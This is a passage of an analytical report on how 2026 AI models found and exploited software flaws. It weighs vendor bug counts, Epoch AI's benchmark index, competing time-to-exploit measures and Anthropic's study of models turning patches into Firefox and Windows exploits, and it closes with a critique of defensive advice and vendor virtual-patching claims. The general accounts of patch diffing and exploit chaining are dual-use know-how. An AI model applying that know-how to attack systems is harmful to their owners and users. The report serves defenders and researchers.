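Companies that had used the new models on their own software had more to report about how well the models found flaws. They reported many flaws, but the comparisons needed to interpret those counts were often poor.

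On 13 May, Palo Alto Networks announced that it had found 75 vulnerabilities in its products, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). The company reported 26 CVEs representing 75 issues, and said its usual volume was fewer than five CVEs a month. A CVE is a catalogue entry that may cover several issues, so the 75 issues are not directly comparable with the usual monthly number. Measured in CVEs, the increase is from fewer than 5 to 26. SecurityWeek put the usual volume at 5 to 10 advisories, which would make the rise about three- to fivefold. On his blog flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer disputed the usual volume, arguing that the company's own advisory feed contradicted it.

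A bigger problem with the comparison is that the 75 issues came from the first full scan of more than 130 products, which would turn up flaws that had accumulated over years. An ordinary month's count mostly reflects what people happened to find that month. It would be better to compare an ordinary month with the second or third full scan, when most of the old flaws are gone.

Mozilla reported much larger numbers and explained them in more detail. In April it fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). Two releases earlier, it had fixed 22 flaws found by Opus 4.6. The roughly twelvefold increase can't be credited to the newer model alone, because Mozilla had built its own harness in the meantime. With that harness, even Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla called an impressive number of previously unknown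 flaws.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 41 reported by outsiders and 111 that Mozilla found itself, in addition to the 271 from Mythos Preview. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models and a third from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for roughly 300 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

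Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla rates a flaw high if it causes the kind of crash that an attacker might be able to use, and it normally doesn't build an exploit to check. This policy is sensible for a defender, since fixing a doubtful bug is quicker than proving it harmless. But it means some of the 180 may not be exploitable, and an attacker would have to combine most such flaws with others to break into someone's computer.

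Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects, and Mozilla had responded by locking all of those objects instead of fixing each flaw separately. Mozilla's logs showed that the model tried the same route many times and failed every time. A change that removes a whole class of attack can therefore stop an agent however often it tries.

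Microsoft announced 16 new flaws in Windows' networking and login software on 12 May, four of them critical. It found them with a harness called MDASH, built by a team that included several winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others debate whether each flaw is real, and a last group tries to trigger it. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) gives no typical count for comparison, so the 16 flaws alone don't show an improvement.

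Microsoft's controlled tests are more informative. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in an unpublished program that Microsoft uses in job interviews, and it raised no false alarms. In old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of the 28 known flaws in the first and all 7 in the second. The models may have read public descriptions of some of those old flaws, and Microsoft had written a special tool for the first component, so MDASH would probably find a smaller share of the flaws in unfamiliar code.

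MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym using models that anybody could buy, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Microsoft concluded that "the harness does the work". The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it was about to offer its harness to customers, but the score supports it, at least for triggering flaws from a description.

### Chains, false alarms and skilled operators

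Several early users were struck by the models' ability to combine flaws. Cisco's Grieco said in Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* that the models could link vulnerabilities into a chain of exploits. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, noticed this too. At Palo Alto Networks, some flaws that weren't worth disclosing separately became serious when the models combined them.

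Companies with a backlog of unfixed flaws like the one Lindner described rate each flaw on its own and leave the minor ones for later. If an attacker's agent can search the backlog for three minor flaws that together allow a break-in, those ratings are a poor guide to the danger. Defenders can run the same search, and Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found it useful for deciding which minor flaws to fix.

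The users seem to disagree about false alarms. Cloudflare reported few. Semgrep had received a grant from OpenAI to test GPT-5.4-Cyber, and its Isaac Evans said the model could "cut through its own hallucinations". He described it proving that a supposed false alarm was a real flaw. Palo Alto Networks had a false alarm rate of about 30%. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, Cisco wrote in a guide for other companies that models so often make confident but wrong claims that unreviewed output is "worthless".

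Most of the disagreement arises because the companies counted at different stages. Cisco described a model's output before anyone checked it, while Microsoft's figure of zero came after a process designed to discard bad reports. A model that is good at writing exploits makes checking much easier, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Palo Alto Networks said the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time in its tests, though it did not say how many flaws they tried or how well protected the targets were.

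Nearly all of these companies thought the models needed skilled people. Grieco said the models worked best with experienced attack testers and a good harness, and Klarich said Palo Alto Networks had spent "a tremendous amount of time" on its own harness. Dhawal Sharma of the cybersecurity company Zscaler stressed speed instead, saying AI could help an attacker move through a network very quickly.

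XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview independently and concluded that it was much better at finding flaws than at judging them, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW rated the model only mediocre at deciding whether a command was safe to run. It was sometimes too literal, and it exaggerated the practical importance of what it found. Its results also suffered more without a running copy of the target than without the source code, since many weaknesses come from how a system is set up.

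Klarich doubted that the need for this expertise would hold attackers back, because understanding attacks is already their profession. That is true of a ransomware gang or a spy agency, but the unskilled attackers whom Sela and Lewis worried about would have to get useful results without being able to tell a good finding from a bad one. Still, any attacker has an easier standard to meet than Palo Alto Networks, which wanted to find every serious flaw in 130 products.

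Klarich now expected attackers to have broad access to such models within three to five months. Five months would be mid-October, the same date he had implied in April, so a month of scanning had not made him more pessimistic about the timing. Cheng and colleagues expected models like Mythos to be widely available in six to 12 months.

### Epoch AI's analysis

On 11 June the research group Epoch AI collected all the public evidence to try to settle how much of the Mythos story was hype. Anthropic had just released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at exploits.

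Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, announced in April, was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), meaning it scored about what the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

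The index helps explain why people had argued over whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Several testers, including AISI in April, had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version. Many older benchmarks were also so nearly solved that they couldn't show a difference between two very good models.

Much of the seven-month lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Anthropic ran its own models on the first three and helped create SCONE-bench, so the index is less independent than the number of benchmarks suggests. AISI's ranges, which Anthropic had no part in running, also show a lead.

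Good models had nearly solved every benchmark Epoch AI had for finding flaws, so it counted published flaws (CVEs) instead. It looked at 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Their counts of high- and critical-severity CVEs were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the counts to rise further, because flaws often enter the CVE catalogue some time after they are discovered.

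A rise on this scale is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show how much better the model was. Anthropic had given out credits, OpenAI had its own defence programme, and the companies had put large teams on the work. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each found one serious flaw for every $1,000 of computing, an organisation that tripled its spending when Mythos Preview arrived would find about three times as many flaws, and the new model would appear responsible on a graph. Epoch AI had some reason to think earlier models could have found many of the same flaws, given AISLE's results with small models and the modest scan of curl.

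The number of flaws a CVE covers also varies. Mozilla groups the flaws it finds internally, so 316 bugs in Firefox 150 became three CVEs, where another company might have published 316. If an organisation changes how it groups flaws, its CVE count can rise or fall without any change in its software.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities might be mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The exaggeration problem XBOW found fits badly with better judgement of severity, though XBOW and Epoch AI weren't measuring the same thing.

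Measuring how much of the improvement came from the model rather than from spending would require giving an old model and a new one the same code and budget. XBOW's test came closest to this. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it had the source code, so it was better at finding them. But it was no longer the best choice on XBOW's benchmarks once the company accounted for likely cost. Giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well or better for less money.

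## How quickly a published flaw becomes an attack

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, a skill attackers can apply to flaws that others have already found and published. CrowdStrike's Elia Zaitsev claimed in April that what once took months now took minutes. Over the year, the industry's most repeated claim became that the time between disclosure and attack had collapsed. Several organisations measure this time, and the figures they published in 2026 place the attack anywhere from a week before a fix exists to 80 days after disclosure.

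### How a fix gives the flaw away

A fix usually changes only a few lines of a program. Anyone who has both versions can compare them, a technique called patch diffing. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it and the old one doesn't, an overlong message will probably break the old one. With open-source software, the comparison takes seconds. With compiled software, the attacker first has to turn the program back into readable code, which lacks the names and comments the programmers wrote.

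The attacker then has to work out how to reach the flaw and write an exploit for it, which used to require scarce experts. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples of the delay. The 2017 WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

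Open-source projects have a further problem, because a fix can be public before users can install it. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap between publishing the repaired code and releasing a version that contained it was 19 days. Even if users installed each release immediately, attackers would typically have had that long to study the flaw.

### Why owners patch slowly

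Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* explains that companies often test a fix before installing it, in case it crashes something they depend on, and that many fixes require downtime. Factory controllers and medical devices are even harder to update because they may have fixed maintenance dates or run firmware that only the manufacturer can change. Even Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automated update service, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's enrolled machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

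Most organisations are much slower than that. For its annual breach report, Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which they ought to fix first. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026). The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

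Exploits accounted for 31% of the known entry points in the breaches Verizon studied, up from 20%. Verizon's researchers attributed this more to trouble keeping up with patches than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). The report shows that attackers can do better without getting faster if defenders get slower. It can't show what the spring's models changed, because its data ended in October 2025, before any of them were public.

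### How the Zero Day Clock works

The most quoted figure came from the Zero Day Clock, a website launched in March 2026 by Sergej Epp, security chief at the cybersecurity company Sysdig. George Kurtz and Bruce Schneier, who otherwise agreed on little that spring, are both signatories.

For each flaw that attackers are known to have used, the project measures the time from the publication of the flaw's CVE entry in the US National Vulnerability Database to the first confirmed exploitation. A negative result means the attack came first. The project groups the results by the year in the CVE number, discards the highest and lowest 5%, and averages the rest. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, 74% of the exploitation dates come from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, and 7% from CISA's catalogue. The other 19% are the dates when somebody published exploit code, used as a substitute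 where older records are thin.

The average time from a flaw's publication to its use in an attack is 830 days, or 2.3 years, for flaws from 2018. Figures for 2026 vary. Evron, Mogull and Lee's *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (2026), the emergency briefing to which Schneier contributed, gives nine hours, and a figure of about 20 hours was also in circulation. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, found 1.6 days in March. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* lists 2.4 days in a table from an audit on 11 May, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported just over a day. By 21 August the average was minus 23 hours, according to Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*.

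The figure swings like this mainly because it is an average of so few flaws. The May audit included 44 flaws for 2026, and about 40 remain after trimming, so a single flaw that attackers first used 40 days after disclosure adds about a day to the average. The project's method also changed. According to an earlier description, Zero Day Clock counted the publication of demonstration code as an exploit and set negative values to zero when it calculated medians, but the later method does neither.

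I wouldn't read much into the hours, since the main sources record exploitation only to the day. If attackers used five of eight flaws on the day of disclosure, counted as zero hours, and the other three the next day, counted as 24, the average would be nine hours whether or not any attacker took that long.

### What the average leaves out

The project's average time to exploit covers only the CVEs with confirmed exploitation, about 3,500 (1.5%) of the roughly 235,000 published since 2018. It therefore measures how soon attackers use a flaw if they use it at all, and a system owner looking at a list of new flaws doesn't know which ones attackers will use.

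The project also acknowledges that its data for recent years are incomplete, which can make the average time to attack look much shorter than it is. Attackers have had about eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018, but only months to exploit one from 2026. Suppose that every year they exploit half of the flaws ten days before disclosure and the other half 400 days after it. Once all the attacks have happened, the average is 195 days. In the year of disclosure, only the early half has happened, so the average is minus ten days, even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

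Gerlach, whose company StackHawk sells tools for testing applications, argues that this bias can only pull the average towards zero, but the example shows that it can also make the average negative. A negative average does prove that some attacks came before disclosure, but attackers were exploiting zero-days long before AI.

Jericho, who works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the project's sources, raised two other problems. One is the starting date, because a CVE entry can appear well after the flaw became public. If a researcher publicly describes a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 5 March and the entry appears on 10 March, the attackers took four days, but the project calculates minus five and labels the flaw a zero-day. Jericho noted that the project showed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. The project counts attacks on the day of disclosure as zero-days,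 which must explain some of the difference, but Google Cloud also reported far fewer for that year, 78.

Jericho's other complaint was that hardly anybody kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018. CISA's catalogue opened in November 2021, and the project uses the date CISA added each flaw to it. A flaw that attackers used in the summer of 2018 could therefore appear to have gone unexploited for three years. Exploit-code dates correct some of these cases, and few of the project's dates come from CISA, so it's hard to tell how much of the 2.3 years is real. Jericho thought the chart showed "more of a data skew than anything else" but could not prove it without the raw data. The project later published instructions for rebuilding its figures from public sources.

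### The same data, 80 days

The Clock's median for 2026 is zero days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days, even though VulnCheck supplies about three-quarters of the Clock's exploitation dates.

Both figures can be right because they group flaws differently. The Clock's figure for 2026 includes only flaws with a 2026 CVE number, which are all recent. VulnCheck counted the 495 flaws of any age that it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and about 30% of them had been public for more than a year. A company with a backlog of old flaws should probably give more weight to VulnCheck's figure.

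That number was also falling, from 120 days in 2025. VulnCheck took this to mean that attackers were exploiting flaws faster, but an increase in new flaws could also lower the number. Organisations published 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months, so the flaws available to attackers were newer on average.

VulnCheck's other counts fit badly with a collapse in the time to exploitation in 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43%. About 200 flaws went from publication to known exploitation within 31 days, similar to 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. If criminals already had cheap exploits, they should have been using a larger share of published flaws. But newly exploited flaws had fallen to 1.4% of newly published ones, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. VulnCheck cautions that many attacks come months or years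 after disclosure, so the proportion for recent flaws may still rise.

Mandiant, which Google owns, measures the time from the release of a fix to exploitation of the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets this as exploitation "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

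Attackers can't reverse-engineer a fix that doesn't exist yet, so the negative values all come from zero-days. If attackers used half of the flaws 30 days before the fix and half 16 days after it, the average would be minus seven days, but owners would still have had 16 days to install the fix in half of the cases. Mandiant's average can also fall because zero-days make up more of the sample. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws were zero-days in 2023, when the average was five days, and suggests that better detection might be one reason for their larger share.

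Figures that leave out zero-days would be more useful to somebody deciding how fast to patch, and Gerlach cites some from Google. Of the published flaws that attackers went on to exploit, they exploited 12% within a day of the fix, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows the median time from disclosure to listing in CISA's catalogue falling from 8.5 days to five, but that depends partly on how quickly CISA updates the catalogue.

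### How much of the fall came before capable AI

The Clock and Mandiant disagree enormously about 2018. They agree much better about when the fall happened.

| Year | Flaws counted by the Clock | Clock average (days) | Clock median (days) | Mandiant average (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 830 | 771 | 63 |
| 2021 | 486 | 304 | 68 | 32 (2021 and 2022) |
| 2023 | 505 | 127 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 2024 | 620 | 53 | 0.5 | −1 |
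| 2025 | 483 | 21 | 0 | −7 |
| 2026, to 11 May | 44 | 2.4 | 0 | not available |

By 2023, 85% of the fall in the Clock's average up to May 2026 had already happened, as had 83% of the fall in Mandiant's average up to 2025. By 2024, the figures were 94% and 91%. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, so AI agents can't have caused much of that fall. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, wrote that even 2025 was not the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

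The decline is less one-sided when measured as a ratio. The Clock's average shrank about sixteenfold between 2018 and 2024, then about twenty-twofold by May 2026. But the second ratio depends on those 44 flaws from a year that was barely a third over. AI may well have sped up attackers in 2026, but the industry's favourite chart isn't good evidence for it, because most of the absolute drop came too early and the most recent part is unreliable.

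### Exploits built from patches

In a study published on 8 June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested the mechanism more directly. They gave Claude models recent security fixes and measured how long the models took to turn them into exploits.

The Firefox part used 18 fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine. Each model got the code change, a severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18, the first in about 12 minutes. The model then had to turn its crash into an exploit that read a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded for eight flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model, succeeded for two.

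Windows was harder because its source code is secret. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026 and gave the models the compiled files from before and after each fix, a machine-made reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short public notice. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the machine. It used eight of them to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control, and the longest of these exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios. This stage cost $15,700, including failed attempts, or about $2,000 per working exploit. No other model produced a working exploit, though Opus 4.8 came close.

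Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and system owners use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait. Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 13 of those 14 and gained full control with one rated "unlikely".

These exploits alone would not have been enough for an attack. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, and the Firefox exploits ran only against the engine, outside the browser and its sandbox. The researchers had also set up the Windows machine to crash at the first memory error, which makes flaws easier to locate. They concede that finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take more time. They conclude that a lone operator without special expertise can turn "a month's worth of patches" into exploits in an afternoon. That seems too strong, because the best model failed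 on 13 of the 21 Windows flaws.

Even so, the study is much better evidence than the Clock that AI can shorten the time between a flaw's publication and an attack, because it compares several models on the same flaws and counts only working exploits. Most flaws in the 2020 analysis took a month or more to exploit, while Mythos Preview took hours to exploit eight flaws in each group.

### What an owner's delay costs

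A company that needs 30 days to install a fix is slower than the median of about 20 days that Gerlach gives for testing and deploying one, but faster than Verizon's 43. If the flaw is disclosed and the fix released on the same day, the company is exposed from when attackers can use the flaw until it installs the fix, a period equal to its patching time minus the time to exploit.

Suppose a company takes 30 days to patch a published flaw. If attackers need 20 days to exploit it, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the 20 days to 20 hours, the company is exposed for about 29 days, nearly three times as long. If attackers then become 20 times faster and need only one hour, the exposure grows by just 19 hours, to a little under 30 days. Jericho mentions a forecast by the Clock that attackers will need one minute by 2028, which would add another 59 minutes of exposure.

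Attackers are already so fast that further gains in their speed would hardly affect this company. Its own delay now matters far more. When attackers needed 20 days, patching on day 20 would have prevented any exposure. If they need only 20 hours, patching on day 20 leaves the company exposed for about 19 days, and each day sooner it patches shortens that by a full day. According to VulnCheck, CISA's 2026 directive on patching recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, which would leave the company exposed for 52 hours.

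A temporary block can shorten the exposure further. If the company has a working virtual patch in place within 24 hours, and it holds until the real fix is in, attackers who need 20 hours have only four hours to get in, while those who need one hour have 23. Attackers' speed still makes a large relative difference to a very fast defender, although even 23 hours is a small fraction of 29 days.

The subtraction gives the longest time the company could be at risk, not how likely it is to be attacked. Most flaws are never exploited, and a break-in may not involve a software flaw. *Zero Day Clock*, a reference page on the project, quotes the emergency briefing's caveat that the fall in time to exploit had not brought a proportional rise in damage. Many of the worst recent incidents had involved stolen passwords, deception or compromised suppliers.

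Patching faster also can't reduce a company's exposure before a fix exists. If attackers start using a zero-day seven days before a fix is released, a company that takes 30 days to install the fix is exposed for 37 days, and faster patching can shorten only the last 30. If a medical device's maker no longer issues fixes, the owner can't patch it and has to block the attack some other way or take the device off the network.

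## What security chiefs were advised to do and what they were sold

Security chiefs could not rely on faster patching alone. In the spring of 2026, some of the best-known people in security published free advice on what else to do, and vendors offered to do much of that work for a fee.

### A briefing written in a weekend

The advice came in an emergency briefing, *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”*, dated 12 April, the Sunday after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was written for the security chief "who needs to walk into a room Monday morning with a credible plan". The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance and sells training, released it with the SANS Institute, a large security training organisation, and two other groups. According to SANS Institute (2026), more than 60 named people contributed over the weekend and more than 250 security chiefs reviewed the text.

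The contributors included Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, and Heather Adkins, Google's security chief. Schneier also contributed, although he thought Anthropic's launch was largely public relations. All spoke for themselves, not their employers.

The announcement shows signs of haste. It credits DARPA's contest with finding 54 flaws in four hours, though the final ran for about 143 hours. It describes the September 2025 espionage campaign as running full attack chains across about 30 targets, though the group broke into only a handful. It repeats the figure of 181 Firefox exploits without mentioning that the sandbox was missing. The advice depends little on these claims.

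The lead author, Gadi Evron, runs Knostic, a start-up that sells AI security, and its technology chief also contributed. The SANS announcement advertised a webcast and two conferences. These people and organisations could expect more business if security chiefs were worried. But much of what they recommended was old advice that a company could follow without buying anything from them.

### Eleven things to do

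The briefing contains a register of 13 risks, 11 actions in order of priority, 10 questions for judging a company's current defences, and material for explaining the problem to a board. The register links each risk to four published frameworks that many companies already use in their reports. Three of the four concern weaknesses in AI systems, so the register apparently covers attacks on a company's own agents as well as attacks by other people's agents.

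Its main warning is that working exploits will arrive faster than companies can patch. It also warns that security teams without AI agents, however skilled, will fall behind attackers who have them, and that a long run of disclosures will burn out security staff unless companies hire more people or buy better tools. Once any company can cheaply search its own software for flaws, a court or regulator may also decide that a company that didn't look was careless.

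The briefing recommends that companies begin some actions within the week and others over the next 45 days, with a 12-month deadline for the longest. The first, for that week, is to point AI agents at the company's own code without waiting for a governance process. This didn't require Mythos Preview. Companies without access could run an ordinary model on their code and would still have "found a ton of vulnerabilities", Phil Venables, a former Google Cloud security chief who contributed to the briefing, later said, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. Venables is now a partner at Ballistic Ventures, which invests in security companies.

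This helps a software company more than a hospital, which buys most of its programs and usually can't see their source code. Skipping governance also has a drawback, because somebody still has to decide whether the company's code can be sent to an outside AI provider and what the agent is allowed to change.

Security chiefs were also advised to prepare for continuous patching, which means installing fixes as they arrive instead of saving them for a monthly maintenance date. To do this safely, a company needs automated tests and a way to update a few machines first.

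Network segmentation divides a company's network into zones with filters between them, so someone who takes over a receptionist's laptop can't connect directly to the payroll database. Segmentation may only slow a capable agent down. AISI's simulated company had four sections, and Mythos Preview still reached its database in three of ten runs. But nobody was watching that network, and on a real one each extra step gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

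Outbound filtering restricts the connections that machines can make to the internet. Many intruders need the victim's machine to download their tools or send out stolen files. A web server that only answers visitors has little reason to start connections, so its owner can block all but a short list of destinations. The coin miners that followed React2Shell would have been much harder to install on a server that couldn't download them. An attacker can still try to hide traffic inside a permitted service.

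With pre-authorised containment, managers agree beforehand which emergency measures the security team or its software may take without asking. This matters because ransomware gangs were already finishing attacks in under an hour, and it can take that long to reach an executive at night. But a false alarm could cut off something important. A hospital might therefore let software disconnect an office laptop but require a person to approve disconnecting a ward.

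The action with the 12-month deadline is to set up a permanent vulnerability operations (VulnOps) team that uses AI to keep searching all the software the company runs. A one-off scan in April would miss code written in May and flaws that only a later model could find.

Segmentation, outbound filtering and containment can limit the damage from a zero-day because, unlike patching, they don't depend on anyone knowing about the flaw.

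### Patching at once or waiting a week

The briefing acknowledges that patching faster conflicts with delaying updates for fear of tampered software. Attackers sometimes break into a software project and add malicious code to an official update, so some companies wait several days before installing anything new, hoping that someone else will discover any tampering first.

If attackers need 20 hours to exploit a published flaw, a company that waits seven days before installing the fix is exposed for a little over six days. But a company that installs every update immediately may be among the first victims of a poisoned one.

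A company can reduce the conflict by, for example, installing fixes for serious flaws in internet-facing systems within a day and holding routine updates for a week. An attacker can still get around this by describing a poisoned update as an urgent security fix. Outbound filtering also helps here, since malicious code does less harm if it can't contact the attacker.

The briefing also described AI defences as not yet mature, but told teams to start using agents immediately. A company can reconcile the two by starting with work that people can check, such as a list of suspected flaws, and being slower to let agents make decisions on a live network. Security chiefs had to keep the briefing's view of AI defences in mind when they read the sales material.

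### How Cato turns a CVE into a filter

Kramer launched Cato's Agentic Security Researchers twelve days before the date on the briefing. One half of the product deals with published flaws and the other with attacks that use unknown flaws. Much more public information is available about the first half.

Cato can block attacks on a customer's servers because its cloud already carries the customer's traffic. If a program crashes when it receives a username of more than 256 characters, Cato can add a rule that drops any login request with a longer username before it reaches the server. This virtual patch doesn't fix the program, but it stops attackers who come through Cato's network from exploiting the fault in that way.

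When a CVE appears, an agent collects the available information, reproduces the attack in a laboratory, and drafts and tests such a rule. Cato then deploys the rule to every customer. Cato's June announcement described this as happening "with human supervision, but without human involvement". But Cato engineers Waizel, Manor and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reducing Time-to-Protect with Cato’s Self-Evolving Vulnerability Protection Agent* that human expertise remained central and that security researchers review each proposed rule.

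The system has 16 steps, with a check after each one, and uses different agents for different kinds of flaw. It tests each draft rule against recent traffic from Cato's records, looking for attacks the rule misses and legitimate requests it would block. Checking for blocked legitimate requests is essential because a rule could stop every attack simply by blocking every login.

Waizel and colleagues tried the system on 20 flaws. Cato already had rules for the first 14, and the team removed them from the test environment so that it could compare the agent's work with them. The agent took between 45 minutes and four hours, with a median of about an hour and 40 minutes, and succeeded in 12 of the 14 runs. Several of its rules were at least as good as Cato's. After improving the system, the team tried six more flaws and got a usable rule for each in 45 to 75 minutes.

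Those last times stop when the agent submits a draft for review, so they leave out the researcher's approval and the deployment to customers. The flaws were also mostly old. Thirteen of the first 14 have CVE numbers from 2019 to 2025, so people had plenty of time to publish exploits and explanations that the agent could use. Two of the six flaws in the second group have numbers from 2024, though Waizel and colleagues call that group "newly disclosed".

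They also describe the second group as flaws for which Cato had no existing protection. One was in cPanel, a program for managing websites, and Cato's public log lists a rule protecting all customers against it from 1 May. The test used a model that came out on 28 May. Perhaps the team removed the old rule first, as it had for the first group, but it doesn't say so in its account.

### What "zero time" can mean

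In March, Kramer promised "zero time from CVE to global live protection". By August, Cato Networks (2026) had changed this to "as fast as 45 minutes" in the announcement of another product. That product's page, *Frontier AI*, warns that the 45 minutes "should not be read as a blanket SLA", meaning a promise that covers every flaw.

Zero is possible when an existing rule happens to stop the new attack. Cato Networks' public log, *Rapid CVE Mitigation by Cato Security Research*, lists several such cases, including a 2025 flaw in the web server Tomcat that a general rule already covered. For other flaws, a person or a system needs time to learn what the attack looks like. In one of the pilot's runs, the agent stopped because there wasn't enough public information about how to exploit the flaw. A software maker that withholds details to slow attackers, as the React team did, also slows anyone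 writing a filter.

"Zero time from CVE" also cannot cover a zero-day that attackers exploit before the CVE exists. Cato's other agent is supposed to catch these attacks by recognising their early signs, but Kramer's post includes no detection rate or false-alarm count for it.

The log also records how long Cato took to protect its customers. Cato noticed the React2Shell flaw on 3 December 2025, offered a rule on 5 December to customers who opted in, and turned it on for everyone on 6 December. Attackers had started exploiting the flaw within hours. Cato's researchers were using the new system by June 2026. For the five critical flaws the log lists from July to October of that year, Cato protected all its customers one day after noticing the flaw in three cases and two days after in the other two. In 2025 this took between zero and three days, so any improvement is small.

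This isn't a completely fair test of the 45-minute figure, because the log contains only selected flaws and these entries give dates but not times. Cato also seems to introduce most rules in stages, which is sensible. A security chief should still ask when a rule will be on for the whole company, rather than how quickly an agent drafted it.

Even a rule that takes a day can be valuable to a company that needs weeks to patch. Cloud delivery also has an advantage over filtering devices in a customer's own offices. Viera (2026), in *From CVE Disclosure to Agentic Protection in 45 Minutes*, points out that those devices often only raise an alert until staff adjust them and switch blocking on. Viera works in Cato's product marketing, but the problem is familiar, and a small company may never get round to making those changes.

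### What the filter can't see

A network filter can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. The Windows exploits in the study by Xiao and colleagues run on a machine the attacker can already use, so a filter in Cato's cloud can't stop them. Two servers in the same office may also exchange traffic directly, and visitors may reach a company's public website without passing through Cato.

Encryption hides the contents of traffic unless the company lets the filter decrypt it. The filter can also miss attacks that exploit logic errors. If a shop's website lets customers open each other's invoices by changing a number in the address, the malicious request looks like an ordinary one. To tell them apart, the filter would need a record of which invoices belong to whom.

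Cato concedes on its product page that an intruder with a valid password and approved tools can look much like a legitimate user, and recommends comparing several kinds of information to tell them apart. It also tells customers there to keep patching. Its chief strategy officer, Eyal Webber-Zvik, was less careful, claiming that once Cato has a rule in place, customers have time to patch "without being at risk of exploitation", as quoted in MSSP Alert's *Cato claims 45-minute CVE protection with agentic AI*.

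Webber-Zvik also claimed that false alarms had been close to zero for years, and that Cato knew of no network security product that protected customers faster. No outside laboratory appears to have tested either claim. Computer Weekly's *AI agents help Cato slash ‘time-to-protect’ from new CVEs* noted that the result came from "experimental conditions". MSSP Alert, a trade publication for companies that manage other firms' security, suggested evidence for buyers to request. A buyer would want to know when Cato noticed the flaw, when it finished, tested and deployed the rule, and whether any customers were harmed. An independent tester would also need to attack the protected server with variations of the exploit that the agent had not seen.

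Palo Alto Networks' *Harnessing AI for Prevention* describes Frontier Virtual Patching, which is meant to protect customers from a flaw before anyone publishes it. The company searches for flaws itself, gets early notice of others from partners, and keeps the resulting rules secret. The method is plausible, but it can cover only flaws that the company or its partners find first, and the secrecy makes it harder for customers to check what a rule does.

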